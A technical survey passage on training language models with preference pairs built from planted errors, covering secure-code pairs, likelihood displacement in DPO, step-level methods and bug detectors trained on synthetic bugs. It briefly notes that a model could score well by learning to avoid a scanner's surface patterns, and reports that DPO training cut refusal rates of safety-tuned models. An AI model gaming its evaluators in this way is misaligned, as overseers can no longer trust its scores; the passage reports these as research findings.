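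*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 preference pairs. Its prompts combine 534 known security issues with 75 Python libraries. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote an insecure program, a secure version and an explanation of the difference. CodeQL and Bandit, which scan code for signs of known weaknesses without running it, flagged 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. After GPT-4o revised its programs once using this feedback, the figure fell to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision reduced it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated.

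The secure and insecure programs may differ in only a line or two. The researchers therefore developed localized preference optimization (LPO), which applies the preference loss only to the tokens that differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_m - \gamma) + \alpha S\big]$$

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\sum_t m_t^{+}\log \pi_\theta(y_t^{+}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\sum_t m_t^{-}\log \pi_\theta(y_t^{-})$$

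$y^{+}$ is the secure answer, $y^{-}$ the insecure one and $|y|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest. Each probability $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The number $\gamma$ sets a target for the gap between the two sums. The SFT term $S$ raises the probability of the secure answer's remaining tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. Unlike DPO, LPO has no reference model.

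Saqib and colleagues used CodeQL and Bandit again to evaluate the trained models. Before training, the tools flagged 56.3% of the programs StarCoder2-7B wrote for a security benchmark. SFT on the secure answers reduced this to 31.6%. Adding DPO on whole answers gave 31.8%, no better than SFT alone, while LPO gave 11.4%. But LPO sometimes made models worse at programming. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of a set of ordinary coding problems after SFT and 28.7% after LPO. Removing the SFT term from StarCoder2's LPO training lowered the flagged share to 8.0%, but it also lowered the model's success on the same coding problems from 38.9% to 27.4%.

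The researchers also tested how much errors in the secure answers mattered:

| Training data for StarCoder2-7B | Secure answers still flagged | Insecure programs after training | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |

Leaving flaws in over a third of the secure answers made results much worse, but removing the last 12.7% made little difference. The preference label can still be correct when a secure answer is flagged, because that answer may be safer than the insecure one.

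The results depend heavily on the two scanning tools, which were used both to improve the training data and to evaluate the models. A model could therefore score well by learning to avoid the patterns the tools look for. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that such tools generally rely on predefined surface patterns and can't detect flaws that depend on other software or on what happens when the program runs.

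### Breaking one step of a logical derivation

As in the baker's problem, an early error in a derivation should carry through to the later steps. Suppose a bakery has four ovens. Exactly one of ovens 1 and 2 is on, exactly one of ovens 2 and 3 is on, and exactly one of ovens 3 and 4 is on. Oven 1 is off. The correct derivation works out the state of the other ovens one at a time. A developer can corrupt its first step by treating "exactly one" as "both or neither", and then either recompute the later steps or leave them alone:

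| Step | Correct | Corrupted, later steps recomputed | Corrupted, later steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oven 2 is | on | off | off |
| 2. Oven 3 is | off | on | off |
| 3. Oven 4 is | on | off | on |

If the later steps are recomputed, steps 2 and 3 apply the rules correctly to a wrong starting point, so the only faulty inference is in step 1. Without recomputation, step 2 leaves ovens 2 and 3 both off, which breaks a rule, and the derivation still ends in the right answer. A process reward model could learn to detect this inconsistency between neighbouring steps, but that would be much less useful on a real solution whose author had carried an early mistake forward.

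Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automated the version with recomputation. Their method uses a symbolic prover, a program that tests whether a statement follows from given facts and rules:

1. Working backwards from a conclusion, the method builds a correct derivation from rule templates, and the prover checks every step.
2. It picks a step and introduces an error that suits the rule at that point. For example, it may ignore one of two required conditions.
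3. The prover recomputes all later steps from the corrupted result.
4. The prover checks whether the corrupted result follows from the original facts and earlier steps. If it does, the method rejects the example.
5. The method translates both derivations into ordinary language, using the same names and background story.

Step 4 serves the same purpose for logic as a check for equivalent mutants would for code, but it doesn't suit every error type. In about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples, the error is in the structure of the derivation, and the corrupted conclusion may well be true. In one published example, a derivation about a baker named Monkey Buns applies a rule before establishing a fact that the rule needs, but still reaches the correct conclusion, so a verifier that checked only the conclusion would accept it.

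For these errors, Chi and Wang check the order and direction of the steps instead. They label a valid step as an error if it repeats something already established, and they mark every step after the first error as invalid. In the Monkey Buns example, this includes steps with true conclusions.

Chi and Wang tested their reward models by reranking. A language model writes eight answers to a question, the reward model scores every step, and each answer receives the score of its weakest step. The answer with the highest score wins. These are the average scores on seven logic benchmarks:

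| How the answer is chosen | Answers from Llama-3.1-8B | Answers from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the original model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Scores from the best comparison model | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Scores after training on corrupted derivations | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Majority vote | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Always picking a correct answer if there is one | 0.860 | 0.800 |

Training on the corrupted derivations improved both models as scorers, though the Qwen version barely beat an existing model adapted for mathematics. The Qwen version clearly beat majority vote, which takes the most common of the eight answers. The Llama comparison with majority vote is unreliable. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for majority vote, but their seven individual scores average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the trained reward model. On one benchmark, they give majority vote a higher score than picking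 a correct answer whenever one exists, which is impossible if both use the same eight answers.

The reward model also became better at finding the first error in mathematics solutions, although its training data contained only logic. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for this task, the Llama model's F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still low.

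Chi and Wang also tested five general-purpose models on 100 of their corrupted derivations. The best, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly but located the first error in only 82.5% of derivations. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. They conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. But some gap is inevitable, because a model has to judge every step up to the error correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a model with 94.1% accuracy per step would judge four steps correctly only 78% of the time.

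### Checks before training

A developer should run the verifier on both answers. The corrupted copy has to fail, and the original has to pass, since a faulty reference solution would produce a pair with two wrong answers. If a corrupted program passes, the developer can run both versions on many more inputs. A single difference in output, such as the one for [3, 9, 4], proves that the mutant is not equivalent. If no difference appears, the safest choice is to drop the pair. The developer should also check why a program failed, because a copy that doesn't run is too easy to reject.

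The reliability of the check depends on the quality of the tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that flawed tests, or tests that cover too little of the code, produce noisy preference pairs, so the project started from 24,000 problems with verified tests. A language model can write missing tests, but Paul and colleagues report that such tests are often brittle or wrong. They also note that most real code depends on other software and can't run by itself. Datasets that require a test run therefore overrepresent small, self-contained programs.

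The developer also needs to confirm where the first error lies, especially when training a process reward model. In a derivation, every step before the edit must be valid and the edited step must not be. A proof checker can confirm this for a formal proof. For a program, comparing the two versions line by line shows whether the edit stayed small. When a language model rewrites a whole function, the bug may be among dozens of harmless changes, any of which the trained model could learn to rely on instead of the bug.

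Finally, the developer should remove duplicates, because different mutations can produce the same bug. In the example function, one mutation changes `v > best` to `v < best`, and another swaps the two sides to get `best > v`. Both programs give the same output for every list of whole numbers, but comparing their text would not show that they are duplicates. Yang and colleagues used at most three successful repairs of any one bug, because repeated examples of easy repairs made their model worse.

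Duplicates can also inflate test results. If one corrupted copy of a program is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model has already seen the correct answer. Developers can avoid this by keeping all versions of a program together in either the training data or the test data. Overlap between the training data and outside benchmarks can cause the same problem. RewardBench, the reward model test by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, also pairs correct programs with buggy ones. As a precaution, Yang and colleagues excluded all 12 software projects that appear in SWE-bench.

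## What happens in training when the two answers are almost identical?

A pair that passes every check can still train a model badly if its two answers are almost identical. For example, when a developer changes one number in a long solution, DPO can lower the probability of the correct answer as well as that of the corrupted one.

### Where the training signal comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The margin, which is the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid, is also a sum over tokens. Suppose a developer changes 36 to 32 at the end of the baker's second step, leaves the third step as 36 ÷ 4 = 9, and each number is a single token. The margin then splits into three parts:

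$$\Delta \;=\; \underbrace{0}_{\text{text before}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(36)}{\rho_\theta(32)}}_{\text{changed token}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta \sum_{t>m} \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_t \mid 36)}{\rho_\theta(y_t \mid 32)}}_{\text{text after}}$$

$m$ is the position of the changed token, and $\rho_\theta$ is still the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, but for a single token. "$\mid 36$" means that the earlier text has 36 at position $m$.

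The terms for the text before the error cancel exactly, however much the model changes, because the same tokens follow the same tokens in both answers. The changed token provides the main signal, which is the contrast the developer intended. The text after the error is also identical, but it follows a 36 in one answer and a 32 in the other, so the model gives it different probabilities and its terms do not cancel.

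### Different probabilities with the same loss

The margin depends only on ratios, so very different models can have the same loss. The table covers only the changed token, with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the right number a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.02.

| | 36 | 32 | All other tokens | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.69 |
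| Only the wrong number falls | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Both numbers fall | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.549 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| The right number rises | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the wrong number becomes ten times less likely and the right number stays as likely as before. In the third row, the right number becomes half as likely and the wrong number twenty times less likely. The ratio of right to wrong has grown tenfold in both rows, so the DPO loss is the same, although the model in the third row now writes something other than 36 more than half the time.

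A benchmark might not reveal the damage, because a model that always writes its most probable token would still write 36 unless another token's probability had risen above 0.45. But if the model sampled its tokens, its chance of getting every number right in a solution with three such numbers would fall from 73% to 9%.

### Why the correct token can fall

Before a network assigns probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for every token. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to add up to one. If training could adjust each logit separately, a DPO step would raise the logit of 36, lower the logit of 32 by the same amount and leave the others alone. The right token would then have to become more probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that the change in its log probability is proportional to

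$$1 - \pi_\theta(36) + \pi_\theta(32),$$

which is never negative. In the example it is 0.12, while the corresponding figure for the wrong token is −1.88. The right token has little room to rise, so most of the change falls on the wrong one. Steps of this kind lead to the last row of the table.

A real network turns the preceding text into a vector $h$, and the logit of each token is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W$. Any change to $h$ therefore moves many logits at once. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{36} - W_{32}$, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

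A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $W_{36} = (3, 0)$ and $W_{32} = (3, 1)$, and let a third token with the remaining probability of 0.08 have the vector $(0, -2)$. The difference $W_{36} - W_{32}$ is $(0, -1)$. A small step of $h$ in that direction leaves the logit of 36 unchanged, lowers that of 32 by one unit and raises that of the third token by two. After normalization, the log probability of 36 falls by 0.14 units and that of 32 by 1.14. The margin between them grows, but the correct token loses probability to a token that appears in neither answer. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which pushes the correct token's probability up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

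### The evidence on likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The training loss falls, but so does the average log probability of the chosen answers. Earlier researchers had attributed it to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained three models, with one to eight billion parameters, on a single prompt with one-token answers.

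In every case the researchers tested, the chosen token's probability fell during training, and at its lowest it was 0.21 to 0.96 below its starting value. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained probability, a shift the researchers call benign. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. "No" and "Never" meant nearly the same thing, so the difference between their vectors contained little of that meaning.

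For longer answers, the theory of Razin and colleagues also involves the vectors $h$ that the network computes at each position. They add these up to get $S^{+}$ for the chosen answer and $S^{-}$ for the rejected one, and define a similarity score called CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^{+}, S^{-} \rangle - \lVert S^{+} \rVert^2$$

They computed the score for every pair in a general preference dataset, trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores, and measured how the probabilities of the chosen answers changed. These probabilities fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

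Edit distance, the kind of measure RISE used to filter its edits, did not predict the fall, although earlier work had suggested it would. A planted one-digit error is therefore not necessarily among the worst cases. Two identical answers have a CHES score of zero, and a pair whose rejected answer is much longer than the chosen one can score well above that. But the experiments included no planted errors, so they do not show where corrupted solutions would rank.

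In a second experiment, the researchers used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, but it meant discarding the other 95%.

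*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reports that both answers can lose probability in a model with 410 million parameters, and that the lost probability goes to outputs that already had high probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual answers over four passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With the paper's own loss function, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a chosen answer loses probability, the figure was 4.21%.

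Some decline in the probability of chosen answers may be unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument based on the average log ratio between the trained and reference models. For answers drawn from the reference model, this average can never be positive, so any change to the model makes those answers less probable on average. However, chosen answers are a selected group, and a textbook solution may not resemble the reference model's output at all, so the argument does not show whether chosen answers also become less probable.

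Displacement is likely to do more harm in mathematics than in conversation. A chat model that becomes less likely to give one polite reply can give another instead, but after "60 − 24 =", nearly every alternative to 36 is wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point and cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning.

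### Identical text after the error

Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of answers that differ in one token in the middle. In their simplified model, a DPO step raises the probability of the correct answer's differing token, lowers the probability of each token after it, and leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged. The probability of the whole correct answer falls more when the shared ending is longer.

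The probability of the shared text falls because DPO updates it in opposite directions in the two answers. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number, 36, and 0.80 after the corrupted one, 32. DPO raises the token's logit in the first context and lowers it in the second. Each update is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.05 for the increase and 0.20 for the decrease. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, both updates act on the same parameters and the net effect is to lower the logit. This requires the shared text to be more probable after the correct token, which is plausible for a solution whose later steps use the right number.

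The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more probable. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the correct one became less probable, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". These changes went in the directions the theory predicted, but the runs did not meet the condition the researchers had derived for a fall. They attribute this to the approximation in their analysis.

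PORT's accuracy also dropped slightly when its pairs included the unchanged later steps, though the drop is within the range of chance.

The formula also suggests that training on such a pair could make a model less likely to recover from its own mistakes. In the baker's pair, the rejected answer contains the error 60 − 24 = 32 but then returns to the correct value with 36 ÷ 4 = 9. DPO can increase the margin by making that return less likely. If the reference model would go back to 36 with a probability of 0.30 after writing 32, cutting this to 0.03 would add 0.23 to the margin, as much as the whole improvement in the table. Recomputing the third step as 32 ÷ 4 = 8 avoids this, because the rejected answer then carries the error forward instead of correcting it. Only experiments on self-correction can show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

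### Holding up the correct answer

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. This directly raises the probability of the correct answer, but the added term can dominate training. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each term pushes up the chosen answer. The strength of DPO's push is $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which starts at 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows, while the SFT term's strength stays at $\alpha$. With the common setting $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term is 20 times stronger at the start and more later, so the model drifts from the reference model and may overfit. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below, the loss behaves much like ordinary DPO.

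Developers have limited this drawback in different ways. Ant Group's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, used a weight of 0.05 for the term in a training phase for mathematics, code and other reasoning. RISE applies the term only when the correct answer has become less probable than under the reference model, because Xu and colleagues expected near-identical pairs to lower its probability. DPO-Positive, an earlier method, instead subtracts a penalty from the margin in that case.

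Cho and colleagues propose a different fix, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the loss can improve by suppressing the rejected answer. It replaces the trained model's probability for that answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^{-} \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability. In the baker's example, the BDPO loss starts at 0.693. It falls to 0.664 when only the wrong number's probability falls, but now rises to 0.696 when both probabilities fall. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if there is only one pair and every training step lowers the loss. Real training uses thousands of pairs, and each step is not guaranteed to lower the loss.

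The price is a weaker push against the error. Once the wrong number's probability has fallen to 0.002, BDPO pushes it down with about a tenth of DPO's force. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on ordinary reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K:

| Training method | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 29.95 |

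BDPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, with one run of each method. DPO with an added likelihood term scored slightly lower than plain DPO, so maintaining the correct answer's probability did not reliably improve accuracy.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise found that an SFT term largely stopped the chosen answers' probabilities from falling. It cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. It therefore makes sense for developers to monitor the chosen answers' probabilities during training, but there is little reason to expect a new loss alone to raise scores.

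### Training on the error alone

Another group of remedies removes the shared text from the loss. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) put the problem and the correct earlier steps in the prompt and compare only the next step. They collected a model's wrong solutions and had people or GPT-4 find the first wrong step in each. The model then continued from the steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen step.

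With 5,000 pairs, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 54.8 to 55.0, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8. A 72-billion-parameter model rose from 61.7 to 62.5 with DPO and to 64.1 with Step-DPO. Step-DPO's advantage over DPO is less than one standard error for the small model and about 1.7 standard errors for the large one. The errors in these pairs were the models' own, so the full answers in a pair could differ in many places besides the mistake.

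The main effort in Step-DPO goes into finding the wrong step, and corruption avoids this because the developer knows where the error is. In a planted-error pair the earlier steps already cancel, so comparing single steps helps only by removing the later ones. Some shared text may remain within the step, such as the words "rolls left" after the number. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one, and they propose scoring all of them.

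Masking goes further by removing every token that the two answers share from the loss. Ant Group used it to repair formatting, on pairs with identical reasoning but different layouts. The loss counted only the formatting parts, so that training would not penalise the valid reasoning in the rejected answer. After this phase, the model's score rose from 80.16 to 80.62 on MATH and from 57.14 to 63.74 on GaoKao, a test based on Chinese university entrance exams. Ant Group's report attributes the improvement to fewer penalties for bad formatting. It does not compare masked with unmasked training, and the pairs contained no planted errors.

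A mask is easy to build when a program has changed one digit, and harder when a language model has rewritten a whole passage. Masking also leaves the shared text without any direct training signal, so the developer may need another loss term to preserve it, like the SFT term in LPO, the masked method for secure code.

Masking also does not guarantee that the correct token's probability rises. In Razin and colleagues' first experiment, each answer was one token long, so there was no shared text to mask, and the chosen token still lost probability. A developer who masks everything except 36 and 32 would still need a likelihood term or a bound like BDPO's to keep the probability of 36 from falling.

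## Do planted errors work as well as the errors models make themselves?

The main objection to planted errors is that a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make. Removing an error can raise accuracy by at most the share of attempts that contain it. Suppose a model answers the baker's subtraction, 60 − 24, with 46 in one attempt out of five (a common borrowing slip) and with 32 in one attempt out of 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, making either answer ten times rarer adds the same 0.23 to the DPO margin. But making 46 rarer prevents an error in 18 attempts out of 100, while making 32 rarer prevents one in only 9 attempts out of 100,000.

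The objection assumes that training on one error affects only that error. Such training might also improve subtraction in general, since the same parameters compute every answer. RISE comes closest to a direct test, and in it edited pairs alone worked about as well as sampled pairs alone. But RISE had the model write the planted errors itself, so the result doesn't show that random errors would do as well. PORT's comparison with a weaker model's steps doesn't settle the question either, because PORT randomised the digits in those steps. The other evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from training methods other than preference pairs.

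### Finding the step that ruins a solution

Some of the strongest early results for natural errors came from Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They looked for the critical steps in a model's failed solutions. The value $Q$ of a partial solution is the probability of reaching the right answer from there, and the advantage of a step is the change it makes to that probability:

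$$A(y_i) = Q(y_1,\dots,y_i) - Q(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

If 90% of the model's continuations succeed after the first step of the baker problem, but only 5% succeed after it writes 60 − 24 = 46, the second step has an advantage of −0.85.

To estimate these values, the researchers took eight failed solutions to each problem, sampled five continuations from each step, and judged the step by the best of them. They called the first step from which the model could not be expected to recover the "first pit". They cut off the failed solution after that step and paired it with a correct solution for DPO. As with Step-DPO, planted errors would make this search unnecessary.

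Setlur and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, with up to 128,000 problems written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It matched the accuracy of SFT on about eight times as many problems, but the gain in accuracy is much smaller than eightfold. In the researchers' fitted curves for SFT, the error rate is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data would cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computation needed for the extra continuations.

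In the MATH experiments, ordinary sampled pairs did not improve on SFT, even after the researchers tuned $\beta$. So a pair has to isolate the step that caused the failure, even when the error is the model's own.

Setlur and colleagues also claim that their pairs help a model unlearn spurious correlations. A solution can reach the right answer despite containing a wrong or irrelevant step, and SFT teaches the model to copy that step too. To exaggerate this problem, the researchers built solutions that ended correctly but contained inserted steps that usually led the model to wrong answers. SFT on these solutions made the model worse. DPO on critical steps from that model's own failures then raised accuracy by more than 6%. If the researchers had planted errors without looking at the model's output, they might not have included these learned mistakes.

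Sampling can also miss mistakes. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a model to find paths through star-shaped graphs. Critical-step pairs from an early stage of SFT sharply reduced the test error, but pairs from an overtrained model did not help. The overtrained model had memorised the training answers, so its attempts at those problems no longer showed the weakness that made it fail on new ones. Corruption could still have produced pairs at that point, but the researchers did not try it.

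### Letting a model go wrong after a correct start

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) controls the error's position but has the model write the error itself. It takes a correct solution written by the model, keeps the steps up to a randomly chosen point, and has the model continue from there at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens appear more often. It keeps a continuation if it ends in a wrong answer.

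In the previous section's example, the reference model favoured 36 over 32 by 45 to 1. At a temperature of 1.4, the ratio falls to about 15 to 1. The researchers found that keeping the temperature high throughout could produce garbled text, so they started at 1.1 and raised it by 0.05 per step, up to 1.4. The DPO loss covers only the steps after the chosen point.

The method relies on the kept steps being correct. Lu, Zhou and colleagues checked 87 solutions with correct final answers and found errors in only 2 of their 369 steps. They then trained four models on a mixture of ordinary sampled pairs and step-controlled pairs, and compared them with models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs:

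| Model | GSM8K, ordinary pairs | GSM8K, mixture | MATH, ordinary pairs | MATH, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, researchers' own SFT | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

The mixture scored higher in all eight comparisons, though half of the gaps were 0.6 points or less. Most of the 2.2-point gap for MathCoder on MATH comes from the harm done by adding more ordinary pairs, since the model had scored 42.9 with fewer of them.

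These results support controlling where an error begins, which corruption also does. They don't show whether the model has to write the error itself. Some of the errors weren't natural anyway, because the higher temperature produced mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use. The researchers also report that the method is not very effective for solutions written purely as code.

### Learning to correct planted errors

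*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice on planted errors helps a model correct its own. The study used supervised training rather than preference pairs. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku, with Sudoku restricted to moves where a cell has only one possible number.

The researchers left 80% of the training solutions correct and planted one to four errors in each of the rest. They followed each planted error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They masked the wrong step from the loss so that the model would have the error in its context but not be trained to produce it. For the baker's problem, a training example would contain 60 − 24 = 46, the admission of a mistake and 60 − 24 = 36, and only the last two would count towards the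 loss.

To make the multiplication errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes of two models trained on correct solutions. Half of the errors they planted in addition steps were mistakes in carrying, and the rest changed digits or shifted the result. They collected 100 natural errors from each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point where each natural error occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors matched at least one planted error digit for digit.

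Even so, training on planted errors improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5%. Sudoku accuracy rose by roughly 10% for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Gemma. The researchers then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some of the errors were planted, and others came from the versions trained only on correct solutions:

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
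|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Detecting an error also did not guarantee correcting it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

The drop was just as severe in Sudoku, which Wu and colleagues chose because its moves are easy to check. This suggests that the drop in multiplication doesn't happen only because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. They conclude that the planted errors included the mistakes the model makes, but not in the contexts where it makes them. This makes sense because a model's own errors cluster where its calculations are unreliable. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54, it may well get 54 again when it checks. But a randomly planted 54 will usually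 appear where the model would have calculated 56, so the error is easy to notice.

The study gives reason for caution about corrupted pairs but doesn't test them directly, because DPO makes an error less likely, which is different from teaching a model to notice and repair it. The study also didn't include a model trained on its own errors for comparison, so it doesn't show that natural errors would have worked better. The researchers tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors, but the models often flagged the mistake in the text or wrote implausible ones.

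### Bug detectors trained on planted bugs

Older research shows the same gap in models that judge code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied detectors trained on equal numbers of correct and deliberately broken Python functions. One detector, which looked for places where the programmer had used the wrong variable, was almost perfect on new planted bugs. On real bugs from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56 percentage points and its precision (the share of its warnings that were right) fell by 7. When the test also included a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%.

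Precision was low mostly because bugs were rare in the final test set, where correct functions outnumbered those with a wrong variable by 183 to 1. A detector trained only on planted bugs wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct functions, so it raised more than 3,000 false alarms while finding 119 bugs. Preference pairs have a similar limitation, since each contains one better and one worse answer and doesn't show how rare errors are.

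He and colleagues therefore added a second phase of training, with a few hundred real bugs and a realistic share of correct code. They tested this on wrong variables and on wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The table gives precision and recall in percent:

| Training data | Wrong variable, precision | Wrong variable, recall | Wrong operator, precision | Wrong operator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
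| Planted bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Planted and real bugs mixed | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic rate | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

Real bugs clearly helped, since replacing them with planted bugs in the second phase lowered both precision and recall, even with the same share of correct code. The planted bugs were useful too, because the 626 real examples of wrong variables were too few to train a detector. A model trained on those alone labelled every function correct. The order also mattered, because in a single mixed dataset the roughly 150,000 planted bugs swamped the real ones.

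These models were small by current standards, and they learned to classify functions rather than rank pairs. Still, the results suggest that planted errors could be useful for a large first round of training, before a smaller round on natural errors.

### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deberate and accidental bugs for models that repair software. They had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either plant a bug in a project or add a new feature. In both cases, they kept the result if it broke at least one existing test.

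They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs from earlier datasets, then on about 1,200 more from a single source. The scores are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the additional repairs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87 |
| Bugs the agent planted on request | 49.87 |
| Planted and other synthetic bugs from SWE-smith | 50.53 |
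| Bugs from reversed human edits | 50.73 |
| Accidental bugs from adding features | 51.93 |

Accidental bugs did best, but their lead over the bugs planted on request was about ten issues out of 500, which could be due to chance. In a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, adding the accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.13 to 40.40.

The two kinds of bug also differed in more than intent. The accidental ones came from edits to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones, and they were harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones. The prompt for deliberate bugs also required that nobody could reliably find them by reading the code. A more ordinary prompt might have produced more useful bugs. In the earlier SWE-smith experiment, training on simple rule-based mutations improved repair about as much as training on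 a model's accidental mistakes. Like SWE-smith, BugPilot tested the bugs as repair exercises, not as rejected answers.

Developers can also mix planted and natural errors. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants bugs and another tries to fix them. When a repair fails, the resulting broken code becomes a new exercise. A planted bug can therefore lead to natural ones, which change as the repairing agent improves.

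### How much does plausibility matter?

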